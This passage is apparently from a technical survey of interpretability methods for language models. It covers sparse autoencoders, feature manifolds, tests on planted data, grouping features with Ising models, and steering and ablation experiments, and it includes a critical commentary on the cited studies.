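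To describe a cluster of inputs, an analyst can count a group of features as active whenever any feature in it is active. If each text in a cluster mentions one day of the week, the feature for each day might be active in only 14% of the texts, but the group would be active in all of them. If the threshold for grouping features is too low, the groups merge until nearly every input activates all of them.

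Keeping the cosine between any two directions from different groups below the threshold does not guarantee that the groups' subspaces are nearly perpendicular, although Engels and colleagues also claim that it does. For example, suppose two unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a cosine of 0.9. The unit vector along $d_1 - d_2$ lies in the plane they span, but its cosine is only 0.22 with $d_1$ and −0.22 with $d_2$, so a threshold of 0.5 would put it in another group. One should therefore measure the angles between two groups' subspaces directly before treating the groups as separate properties.

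## Tests on data with known structure

Nobody knows the true directions in a real layer, so an analyst can judge a method only indirectly, for instance by its reconstruction error or by whether people can name what it finds. A method can do well on both measures and still return the wrong directions. Researchers can test a method more directly by choosing the directions themselves, building artificial activations from them and checking how many the method recovers.

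### Low error with the wrong directions

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built activations of 64 numbers from 256 random directions, with about four to eight active at a time. The 200 sparse autoencoders trained on this data rebuilt the activations almost perfectly but found few of the directions. Of the 51,200 possible matches (256 for each autoencoder), only 215 reached a cosine of 0.95. Doubling the training time in one setting barely changed this, and doubling the dictionary to 512 directions raised the share of matches only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

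The low error is weak evidence that the autoencoders learned the data's structure, because they used 75 to 123 active directions per activation in a 64-dimensional space. A dictionary of any 64 perpendicular directions and their opposites would rebuild every activation exactly, even if the directions were chosen without using the data.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the target number of active directions to the true average, which is 20 of the 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. Three types of autoencoder recovered almost none of the true directions, although they explained 67–73% of the variance. A fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest weights, recovered nearly all of the true directions in one version of the data.

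Artificial data can also test the scores that researchers use to compare autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) evaluates 35 trained autoencoders alongside three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one that contains the true directions. A score that fails to rank the perfect one above the damaged ones does not measure how well an autoencoder recovers the true directions.

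### Sums of curved sets

These tests plant single directions, but some concepts need more than one, such as the circle of weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues therefore plant manifolds, by which they mean curved sets of activations with few dimensions. In an additive mixture of manifolds, each activation is a sum of points from a few of these sets:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

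Here $S$ lists the manifolds that are active for the input. The activation for "It rained in Osaka on Tuesday" might combine a point on the circle of weekdays with a point on a surface of places. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions, which is 2 for a circle and 3 for a sphere. Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if some group $G$ of at most $k$ dictionary directions satisfies

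$$\Big\| m - \sum_{a \in G} z_a(m)\, d_a \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $z_a(m)$ is the weight that the encoder gives direction $d_a$. The same small group has to rebuild every point of the manifold.

### A circle whose points have no feature in common

One example is a circle of radius 1 around the origin and a dictionary with the directions right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1). As before, each direction's weight is the point's position along it, or zero if that position is negative.

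| Angle | Point | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | Right, up |
| 135° | (−0.71, 0.71) | Left, up |
| 225° | (−0.71, −0.71) | Left, down |
| 315° | (0.71, −0.71) | Right, down |

The points at 45° and 225° share no active feature, and no feature is active on more than half of the circle. PCA would show that all the points lie in one plane, but counting features would suggest that they have nothing in common.

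This example also shows a problem with the definition of capture. The definition allows only two directions, but with non-negative weights, two directions can reach only a wedge of the plane, and rebuilding the whole circle takes at least three. A ReLU autoencoder therefore can't capture a circle around the origin in the strict sense, however well it is trained.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from such a circle. The features divided the circle into arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly as the arcs became narrower. Dividing a manifold this way could use up a large dictionary of features. In one simulation with 100 million features, a single common manifold took up so many that the autoencoder found only 3 million separate properties.

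But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, extra features soon stopped helping the autoencoders, which did not tile. One likely reason is that a ReLU feature is active on one side of a straight line. A line that cuts off 52° of a circle of radius 1 cuts off about 127° of a circle of radius 2, so the feature can't stay narrow at every distance. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real networks.

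### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a small group of directions does capture a manifold. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. The theorem requires that:

- the manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions, which determines how many directions to look for;
- some $k$ dictionary directions span that subspace, since otherwise no group of that size could rebuild every point;
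- $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, so that no other small group of directions can imitate the right one;
- the reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$, since a code that misses the manifold can't reveal its subspace.

An idealised sparse encoder then captures the manifold with an error of order $\lambda$. The encoder in the proof is orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction most aligned with what remains unexplained, then refits all the weights.

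The bound on $\mu$ ensures that two different codes, each using at most $k$ directions, can't produce the same point. Together the codes involve at most $2k$ directions, and any $2k$ directions in the dictionary are linearly independent when $\mu$ is below $1/(2k-1)$.

This condition is strict because it applies to the whole dictionary. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere, so a single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.5 makes the condition fail for every manifold with $k$ above 1. Even 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the sizes used in the experiment below, would include about 15 pairs with a cosine above 1/3 on average. A dictionary that tiles a circle finely exceeds the limit by much more, because neighbouring directions are nearly parallel.

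The guarantee also doesn't extend to a trained encoder. Suppose the manifold is the line segment from $-d_1$ to $d_1$, and the dictionary contains three unit directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, in the same plane and all 120° apart. Then $k = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and the limit is 1, so the conditions hold. The three directions sum to zero, so a ReLU encoder can rebuild $-d_1$ exactly as $d_2 + d_3$. The error is zero everywhere on the segment, but no single direction captures the whole segment. Matching pursuit would instead represent $-d_1$ by giving $d_1$ a weight of −1.

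The most demanding assumption is that the dictionary already contains the right directions, which is usually what an analyst wants to find out. A better encoder doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested autoencoders on large artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. Autoencoders with a matching-pursuit encoder reduced their error by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features.

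### Shattering, capture and dilution

To see what trained autoencoders do, Bhalla and colleagues embedded 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They used six versions of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred every shape on the origin, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in a random subspace. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

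They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 dictionary directions on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active directions per input. For each manifold, they measured how much of its contribution a few directions could rebuild, how many directions were active on it and how widely each direction's activity spread over it. They distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Directions used for one manifold | Which are active at a given point |
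|---|---|---|
| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | One or a few, different in each region |
| Capture | About $k$ | The same small group everywhere |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | Several, in overlapping groups |

When allowed only a few active directions, the autoencoders shattered the manifolds. They captured them best with around four active directions. When allowed more, they showed dilution, with several redundant directions active at each point. At the lowest settings, unrelated manifolds also shared directions, so the manifolds were not divided into regions as cleanly as the definition of shattering describes.

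The best setting can't have produced capture in the strict sense, because it allows only four active directions, while four manifolds drawn at random from the 48 occupy 10.5 dimensions on average. That leaves about one active direction per manifold. The score shows a weaker result, that a few directions rebuilt each manifold better at this setting than at others.

The data also don't meet Bhalla and colleagues' condition for superposition, which is that the manifolds' subspaces have more dimensions in total than the layer. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total and the layer has 128, so a linear map could separate all the manifolds exactly. This makes the result stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders, since they fragmented the manifolds even though the layer had enough dimensions for all of them, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a layer has too few.

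### Grouping features that fire together

If an autoencoder spreads a manifold over many features, an analyst can still try to put the group back together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_a$ be 1 if feature $a$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\, s_a s_b + \sum_a c_a s_a\Big)$$

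The numbers $c_a$ account for how often each feature is active, and the coupling $J_{ab}$ measures how the activity of two features depends on each other. For a model with only two features, it is

$$J = \frac{1}{4} \ln \frac{P(\text{both})\, P(\text{neither})}{P(\text{only } a)\, P(\text{only } b)}$$

Suppose each of two features is active in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, both are active in 1% of inputs and $J$ is 0. $J$ is about 1.7 if both are active in 9% of inputs, and about −0.6 if both are active in 0.1%.

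With more features, the coupling between two of them measures the dependence that remains after accounting for all the others. Features for "goal" and "referee" may both be active in texts about football, but if a football feature fully explains this, their coupling is zero even though they are correlated.

Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, shattered ones negative couplings and diluted ones a mixture. The method looks for groups of features with strong couplings of either sign, then runs PCA on each group's weights to check that a few components dominate. On the artificial data, the groups matched the planted manifolds most clearly when the autoencoder had about 8 to 16 active directions, and the features in each group together reproduced the manifold's shape.

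Engels and colleagues' method of grouping similar directions works only if the dictionary covers a manifold with closely spaced directions. With 24 evenly spaced directions around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. This falls to 0.71 with eight directions and to zero with four. Any positive threshold would put the right and up features in the earlier example in different groups. An Ising model could still link the right and left features, because they are never active together.

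### Manifolds in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures for grouping features in Llama 3.1 8B. They had already located the manifolds for colours, days and temperatures with labelled prompts, and they took the three features most relevant to each concept. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, separated the three groups of features most clearly. The cosine between directions and the correlation between weights did not recover the groups.

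This test is small and gives no reason to prefer the Ising model over the simpler measure. Colours, days and temperatures also tend to appear in different texts, so the features might separate by topic even if they had nothing to do with a manifold. Days and months would be harder to separate because they often occur together.

Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues interpret as degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They have no known answer to check this against, because nobody planted or labelled that group.

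*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a group of features can seem to form a triangle or tetrahedron only because each feature covers a different part of the space. It therefore tests whether position within the shape predicts more than the best single feature does, and runs the same test on control groups. The uncertainty group would be more convincing if it passed a similar test.

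It is also hard to tell whether rare features exclude each other. In the dictionary that Bhalla and colleagues used, about 64 of 32,768 features are active per token, so an average feature is active on 0.2% of tokens. Two independent features this rare would occur together on about four tokens in a million, so distinguishing them from features that exclude each other would take many millions of tokens.

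Bhalla and colleagues compared five types of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama. The autoencoders mostly diluted the known manifolds, meaning that rebuilding a manifold took many more features than its subspace has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Individual features matched poorly between autoencoders, but the positions that different autoencoders gave to points along a known manifold agreed well, so a group of features is more reproducible than any one feature in it.

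### Dictionaries made of blocks

Another approach is to learn the groups during training. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. An input activates a small number of whole blocks, and the weights within an active block can be positive or negative, so a single block can represent the entire circle.

The test used 128 planted sets in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time. Half were line segments and half were curved. Together the sets need well over 128 dimensions, so this layer is crowded. The score is the share of a set's variance that its best-matching block explains.

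| Method | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse methods | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE, another method with multi-dimensional units | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |

The sparse autoencoder could also use negative weights, and for each set it had as many directions as the set's subspace has dimensions. Its low score therefore comes more from its lack of blocks than from having too few directions or being limited to positive weights.

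The mixture of factor analyzers does badly because it could need a separate region for each of the more than ten million combinations of four sets. When Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces the mixture had learned but added several together for each activation, the score rose to 0.88. So the mixture had found most of the planted subspaces, and its low score came from how it combined them.

The mixture fails because it fits each region to the whole activation, so it doesn't choose points in the two subspaces whose weighted average is the activation. Fel and colleagues instead say that a weighted average of points in two subspaces can't reach the sum of the subspaces. That is incorrect, since (6, 0) and (0, 8) lie on the two axes and their average is (3, 4).

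The comparison favours the block-sparse methods because its data follow their assumptions. If each activation came from a single region, the mixture would be the natural choice. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) supports the use of blocks by proving that every dictionary that minimises its training objective recovers a feature's subspace. However, training may not reach the minimum. Earlier theory showed that when one feature occurs only with another, the best dictionary for an ordinary sparse autoencoder merges the two. Plascencia's data contained many such pairs, but none of the 200 autoencoders merged any.

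### What planted data leave out

The manifold tests build in directions along which inputs vary, so they hardly test whether a method can find directions that inputs share. Every manifold in Bhalla and colleagues' data is centred on the origin, so the inputs on which a given circle is active have no distinctive average position. In the circle's plane, these inputs also vary more than other inputs, most of which have only a little interference there from other manifolds. Their variance ratio in the plane is about 7, so a search for low ratios would rank the plane last.

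A better test for shared directions would move the circle away from the origin, for example to the points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 2)$. All inputs with this circle would have a value near 2 on the third axis, while inputs without it would have a value near zero. A method should report the third axis as shared and the first two as directions of variation.

Artificial data are also simpler than text. Bhalla and colleagues chose the active manifolds at random, made them equally common and added almost no noise. In real text, some concepts are thousands of times more common than others, and related concepts appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's datasets include correlations and hierarchies, and reproduce several known problems of autoencoders trained on language models. This makes them more realistic, but data structured differently from text could produce the same problems.

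Failing a test on data with planted directions is more informative than passing one. There is little reason to trust a method on a real layer if it can't recover directions from data that fit its assumptions, while a success is evidence about real layers only to the extent that their activations resemble the planted data.

Researchers can also test a real network on inputs whose structure they know. Fel and colleagues gave the image classifier InceptionV1 artificial curves at every orientation. Individual neurons and ordinary sparse features each responded to a narrow range of angles, whereas one block of 16 directions responded to all the angles and arranged them in a loop. Because the true orientation of each curve is known, this is good evidence that the block represents orientation, but it doesn't establish that the network uses those directions as a unit.

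Researchers can also add a known vector to the real activations of a randomly chosen set of inputs and check whether a method finds it. This keeps the correlations and noise of the real layer, but the planted direction is still one the network never learned to use. Planted data can't show which directions affect a network's output. To find those, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the network does, as Bhalla and colleagues did by steering Llama between centroids.

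## Interventions on shared directions

A direction can describe a cluster very well and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose the later layers use an activation $h$ only through the number $w \cdot h$. Adding an amount $\varepsilon$ of a unit direction $v$ changes that number by

$$w \cdot (h + \varepsilon v) - w \cdot h = \varepsilon\,(w \cdot v)$$

which is zero if $v$ is perpendicular to $w$. In the toy layer, the film direction has the lowest variance ratio for the film reviews. But if the later layers use only formality, so that $w = (0, 0, 1)$, changing an activation's film coordinate does nothing. The variance ratio can't reveal this because it depends only on the activations.

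Similarity in activations also doesn't always match similarity in behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of the language model Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different trait, such as caring about humans or acquiring resources. Each trait's direction is the average change that fine-tuning caused in the activations for 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of directions had a positive cosine similarity, largely because the directions shared an axis that made up about half of each one's length. With that axis removed, the directions for behaviourally opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits.

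### Three ways to change an activation

An analyst can move an activation toward a cluster's centroid $\mu$, shift it along the cluster's directions of variation (the columns of $W$), or remove a direction $v$ that the members share. The table shows each intervention applied to the court ruling at (−3, 0, 4), with a background mean $m$ of zero.

| Intervention | New activation | Court ruling afterwards |
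|---|---|---|
| Move toward the film reviews' centroid | $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu$ | (1, 0, 2), for $\alpha = 0.5$ |
| Shift within the local subspace | $h + Wz$ | (−3, 2, 4), for a shift of 2 in genre |
| Remove the film direction | $h - \big(v \cdot (h - m)\big)\,v$ | (0, 0, 4) |

Moving an activation toward a centroid shrinks its offset from the centroid by the same factor in every direction, so this also erases details of the original text. Shifting the activation within the local subspace changes only properties that vary among the cluster's members. For an outsider like the court ruling, such a shift changes the genre coordinate without making the text a film review.

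Removing a shared direction makes the cluster less distinct from other inputs. It doesn't push the members further apart, because they already have nearly the same value along that direction and so all move by nearly the same amount. In the toy layer, the variances along film, genre and formality were 0.1, 2.5 and 0.1 within the cluster and 9, 4 and 4 in the background. With these values, the expected squared distance between two film reviews is 16% of that between two random texts. Removing the film direction from all texts raises this to 33%, and removing formality as well raises it to 63%. Removing only genre lowers it to 1.5%.

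If $v$ comes from minimising the variance ratio, it is a reading direction, and subtracting it may disturb other properties. With $B$ for the background covariance, a safer version is

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot (h - m)}{v^\top B\, v}\; B v$$

This resets the reading along $v$ to the background mean and leaves unchanged every reading that is uncorrelated with it across the background.

### Swapping one variable between inputs

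Researchers use localization tests to find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. They run the model on two inputs, copy part of one input's activation into the other's, and check whether the answer changes as it should. In RAVEL, a benchmark about attributes of entities such as cities, the variables are continent, country and language. Copying Tokyo's continent into a prompt about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. In MCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the right answer.

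Shafran and colleagues intervened on activations using their mixtures of factor analyzers, with desiderata-based masking (DBM) to learn from labelled examples which centroids and loadings to copy. Fitting the mixtures needs no labels, but choosing which parts to copy does, as it does for the sparse autoencoders in the comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent. The DBM column shows results from applying the mask directly to the numbers in the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions themselves from labelled examples.

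| Model | Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
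| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the sparse autoencoders on all eight tests, PCA on seven and DBM on five, but DAS beats it on six. The comparison with the autoencoders isn't quite fair, because Shafran and colleagues fitted small mixtures to each benchmark's training inputs, whereas the public autoencoders were trained on general text. They also reported the mixture's results at its best settings on the validation data.

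### Which region, or where in the region

Shafran and colleagues then repeated the tests on Gemma, copying only the centroids. The RAVEL scores stayed about the same, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but MCQA fell from 80 to 39. They conclude that some variables depend on which region an activation is in, and others on its position within the region. This is plausible, since cities on different continents could well fall into different regions, while moving the right answer from first place to third hardly changes what a text is about.

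One of their controls complicates the RAVEL half of this conclusion. They fitted a single factor analyzer, which has one centroid for all inputs and as many loadings as one region of the mixture, and it matched the mixture on RAVEL. Swapping centroids does nothing when there is only one, so either the loadings can also encode a city's continent, or the RAVEL score hardly depends on what is swapped.

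The scores for individual layers make the second explanation a serious possibility. In Llama, the mixture scores 81 or 82 on continents at every layer from 14 to 31, the last layer. The other methods peak earlier and then decline, with DBM falling from 78 to 65. No attention step moves information between tokens after the last layer, so changing the city's token there can't affect the answer. If Shafran and colleagues changed that token, as is usual for RAVEL, 82 may be the unedited model's score, since some of the test pairs require the answer to stay the same. Measuring the unedited model on the same data would show whether it is.

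The MCQA result is better evidence. In Gemma, the mixture scores 36–47 at every layer before 17 and then jumps to 80, so a score of 39 means the centroids carry almost no usable information about the answer's position. The single factor analyzer does just as badly, scoring 35 on both models. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that complex variables need local directions. But PCA also uses one set of directions for all inputs, and it scores 78 on Gemma and 74 on Llama, so the single analyzer may have done badly because it had too few directions.

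### Steering toward a centroid

Steering means changing activations during generation to make the model write about a chosen concept. Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 centroids or autoencoder features at a time and had the model continue the words "I think that". They tried about 15 steering strengths for each and generated eight continuations per strength. GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength.

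They compared moving activations toward centroids with two other methods: adding autoencoder directions, and difference-in-means, which adds the average activation on texts about a concept minus the average on neutral texts. Moving toward centroids did better than both in most settings, roughly doubling the median score on Gemma and raising it by about a third on Llama, where layer 8 was an exception. Using more regions brought no consistent gain. Two supervised methods beat all of these: naming the concept in the prompt, and ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled data.

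The gain came from the concept ratings. Fluency was lower, at 0.84–0.90 on Gemma compared with 0.97–1.00 for the autoencoders, perhaps because moving toward a centroid erases some of the context.

The loadings had narrower effects than the centroids in the published examples. In a region about sleep, moving toward the centroid promoted words such as "sleep" and "apnea", while moving along individual loadings promoted either names of sleep disorders or words about waking. These examples show that directions of variation can also affect the output, although Shafran and colleagues didn't score the loadings in the main test.

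### Is moving toward a centroid comparable with adding a direction?

The two operations are more alike than they look, because

$$(1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu = h + \alpha(\mu - h)$$

Moving an activation toward a centroid adds a vector that depends on the starting activation, and it can't overshoot the centroid while $\alpha$ is at most 1. Adding a fixed direction moves every activation by the same amount and has no natural stopping point. Shafran and colleagues chose the better operation for each method in a separate test on 100 centroids and 100 features in Gemma.

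| Average final score | Move toward | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| Autoencoder directions | 0.177 | 0.195 |

They take the first row as evidence that a centroid works as a location rather than a direction. But a centroid includes whatever is common to all activations in the layer, and adding it at full strength doubles that common part. A fairer test would subtract the overall mean from the centroid before adding it.

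In this smaller test, the centroids' average score was only 23% higher than the autoencoders', and both were low on a scale that runs to 2. The methods were also tested on different concepts. The judge rated each centroid against a description written from its own typical contexts, but rated each autoencoder feature against one of the public descriptions mentioned earlier, which are often vague. Difference-in-means used the same public descriptions as its target concepts. A vague description would lower the score even if the intervention worked well, and broad themes may be easier to steer toward than narrow features. The results therefore support centroids as a practical tool more than they support any claim about why centroids work.

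One argument for moving activations to a destination rather than along a direction is that a single shift can't bring a scattered group of activations onto a target with several clusters. *IDEEA* (2026) matches source clusters to target clusters and gives each its own shift. In the attention heads it illustrates, the activations moved this way overlap several of the target's clusters, while a single direction shifts all the activations equally and misses most of the clusters. However, these are the three heads in each model with the largest gap between the two methods, so the advantage is smaller in other heads.

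### From one centroid to another

Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations between the centroids of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. They worked in the principal components that held 90% of the variance in a concept's activations, took five to ten steps between neighbouring centroids, and applied each shift to a base prompt at layer 19. The probabilities of the relevant words, such as seven temperature words from "freezing" to "burning", changed smoothly. This is evidence that the model uses position along these curves, although a comparison with equally large shifts in other directions would strengthen it.

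Moving an activation along a straight line is easier between neighbours because the path stays close to real activations. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between Wednesday and Thursday is at 90% of the radius. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is at 22%, near the centre, where there are no real activations.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving activations along a curve with moving them along a straight line. They asked Llama questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the resulting centroids. They then replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve or along a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer passed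 through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how well distances between centroids predict differences between the model's output probabilities.

| Task | Correlation for distance along the curve | Correlation for straight-line distance |
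|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem. If both curves pass through the values in order and space them fairly evenly, the two distances both grow with the number of steps and must correlate strongly. The steering results are better evidence because they involve changing the model's activations.

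*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds the same problem with straight lines in activations that track the mean of a distribution of numbers. Steering straight from one centroid to another produced predictions far from the intended distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, treat both routes as shortest paths under different measures of distance. They point out that existing curve methods need labelled centroids and a known order, such as a sequence or a cycle, and propose a version that needs neither. This matters for unlabelled clusters, where an analyst has centroids but doesn't know their order.

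### Removing a shared direction

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour. To test whether the model normally depends on that direction, researchers remove it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) fixed individual units at a constant value and measured how much performance fell. Performance fell more when a unit was fixed at its average than at zero, so researchers should report removal results for more than one replacement value.

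*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests a direction associated with a response mode called "derailing" by removing it at all 80 layers of a language model, since later layers can restore a component removed at only one. Derailing fell from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. When a random direction was removed instead, 19 and 23 responses still derailed. The directions fitted on the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the sample. But a random direction is a weak control because it usually overlaps little with anything the model represents strongly.

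A complete test on a cluster would remove its shared directions, then check whether the cluster becomes less distinct and whether the model's behaviour changes. No published study appears to do both for unlabelled clusters. The closest is *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which uses clusters labelled by language. It averages a model's activations on inputs in each of 11 languages, finds the directions along which these averages differ, and removes them. In a PCA plot, the language clusters then moved closer together, toward English. The model also answered non-English prompts in English more often.

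The clusters move together largely because removing every direction along which their averages differ makes those averages equal on the data used to find the directions. The switch to English is more informative because the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

Zhao and colleagues then removed the directions in the middle layers and put them back in the upper ones, so that the model would still answer in the right language. Accuracy on school maths problems rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in ten models. The researchers take this as evidence that language and reasoning are separable.

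Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the same kind of language directions more strictly. They removed ten directions and checked whether a linear classifier could still identify the language. A classifier trained before the removal fell to 24–36% accuracy in three of four models, but one retrained afterwards stayed above 99.7%, so the ten directions didn't contain all the information about language. One likely reason is that they found the directions on one set of maths problems and tested on another, where the languages' average activations could also differ along other directions.

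They also ran a stricter control, which *From Behavior to Mechanism* lacks. Removing ten random directions left the original classifier at 100% accuracy, but removing the ten directions of greatest overall variance, found without language labels, lowered its accuracy about as much as removing the language directions did. A drop in an existing classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the removed directions are specific to a concept.

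Punglia and colleagues then tried 37 versions of the intervention on the model Qwen2.5-7B, counting an answer as a full success only if it was correct and in the language of the question.

| Intervention | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half the usual dose | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, usual dose | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

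The version with the most correct answers gained three points in accuracy but lost almost nine in full successes, because the model often switched languages. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones raised accuracy by a similar amount without changing any activations, but the model then almost never answered in the original language. Removing a single direction slightly improved both measures, but Punglia and colleagues selected that direction on the same problems they used to evaluate it, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

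*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a test for unlabelled groups that measures only behaviour. It clusters possible continuations of a text, strengthens or weakens the sparse features behind each cluster's most central member, and measures whether the model's preference for that cluster changes. Because the test clusters outputs, it doesn't show whether the directions shared by a cluster of inputs matter.

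To test a cluster of inputs, an analyst could find its shared direction using half of the members, then remove that direction from the activations of the other half and of the background inputs. The analyst should measure distances between activations in later layers, because at the edited layer the result follows from the variances alone. If the cluster is still as distinct a few layers later as it was without the edit, the model has rebuilt the difference from other information. Removing the shared direction should also change the output more than removing a different direction with the same background variance, when both edits move the activations equally far.
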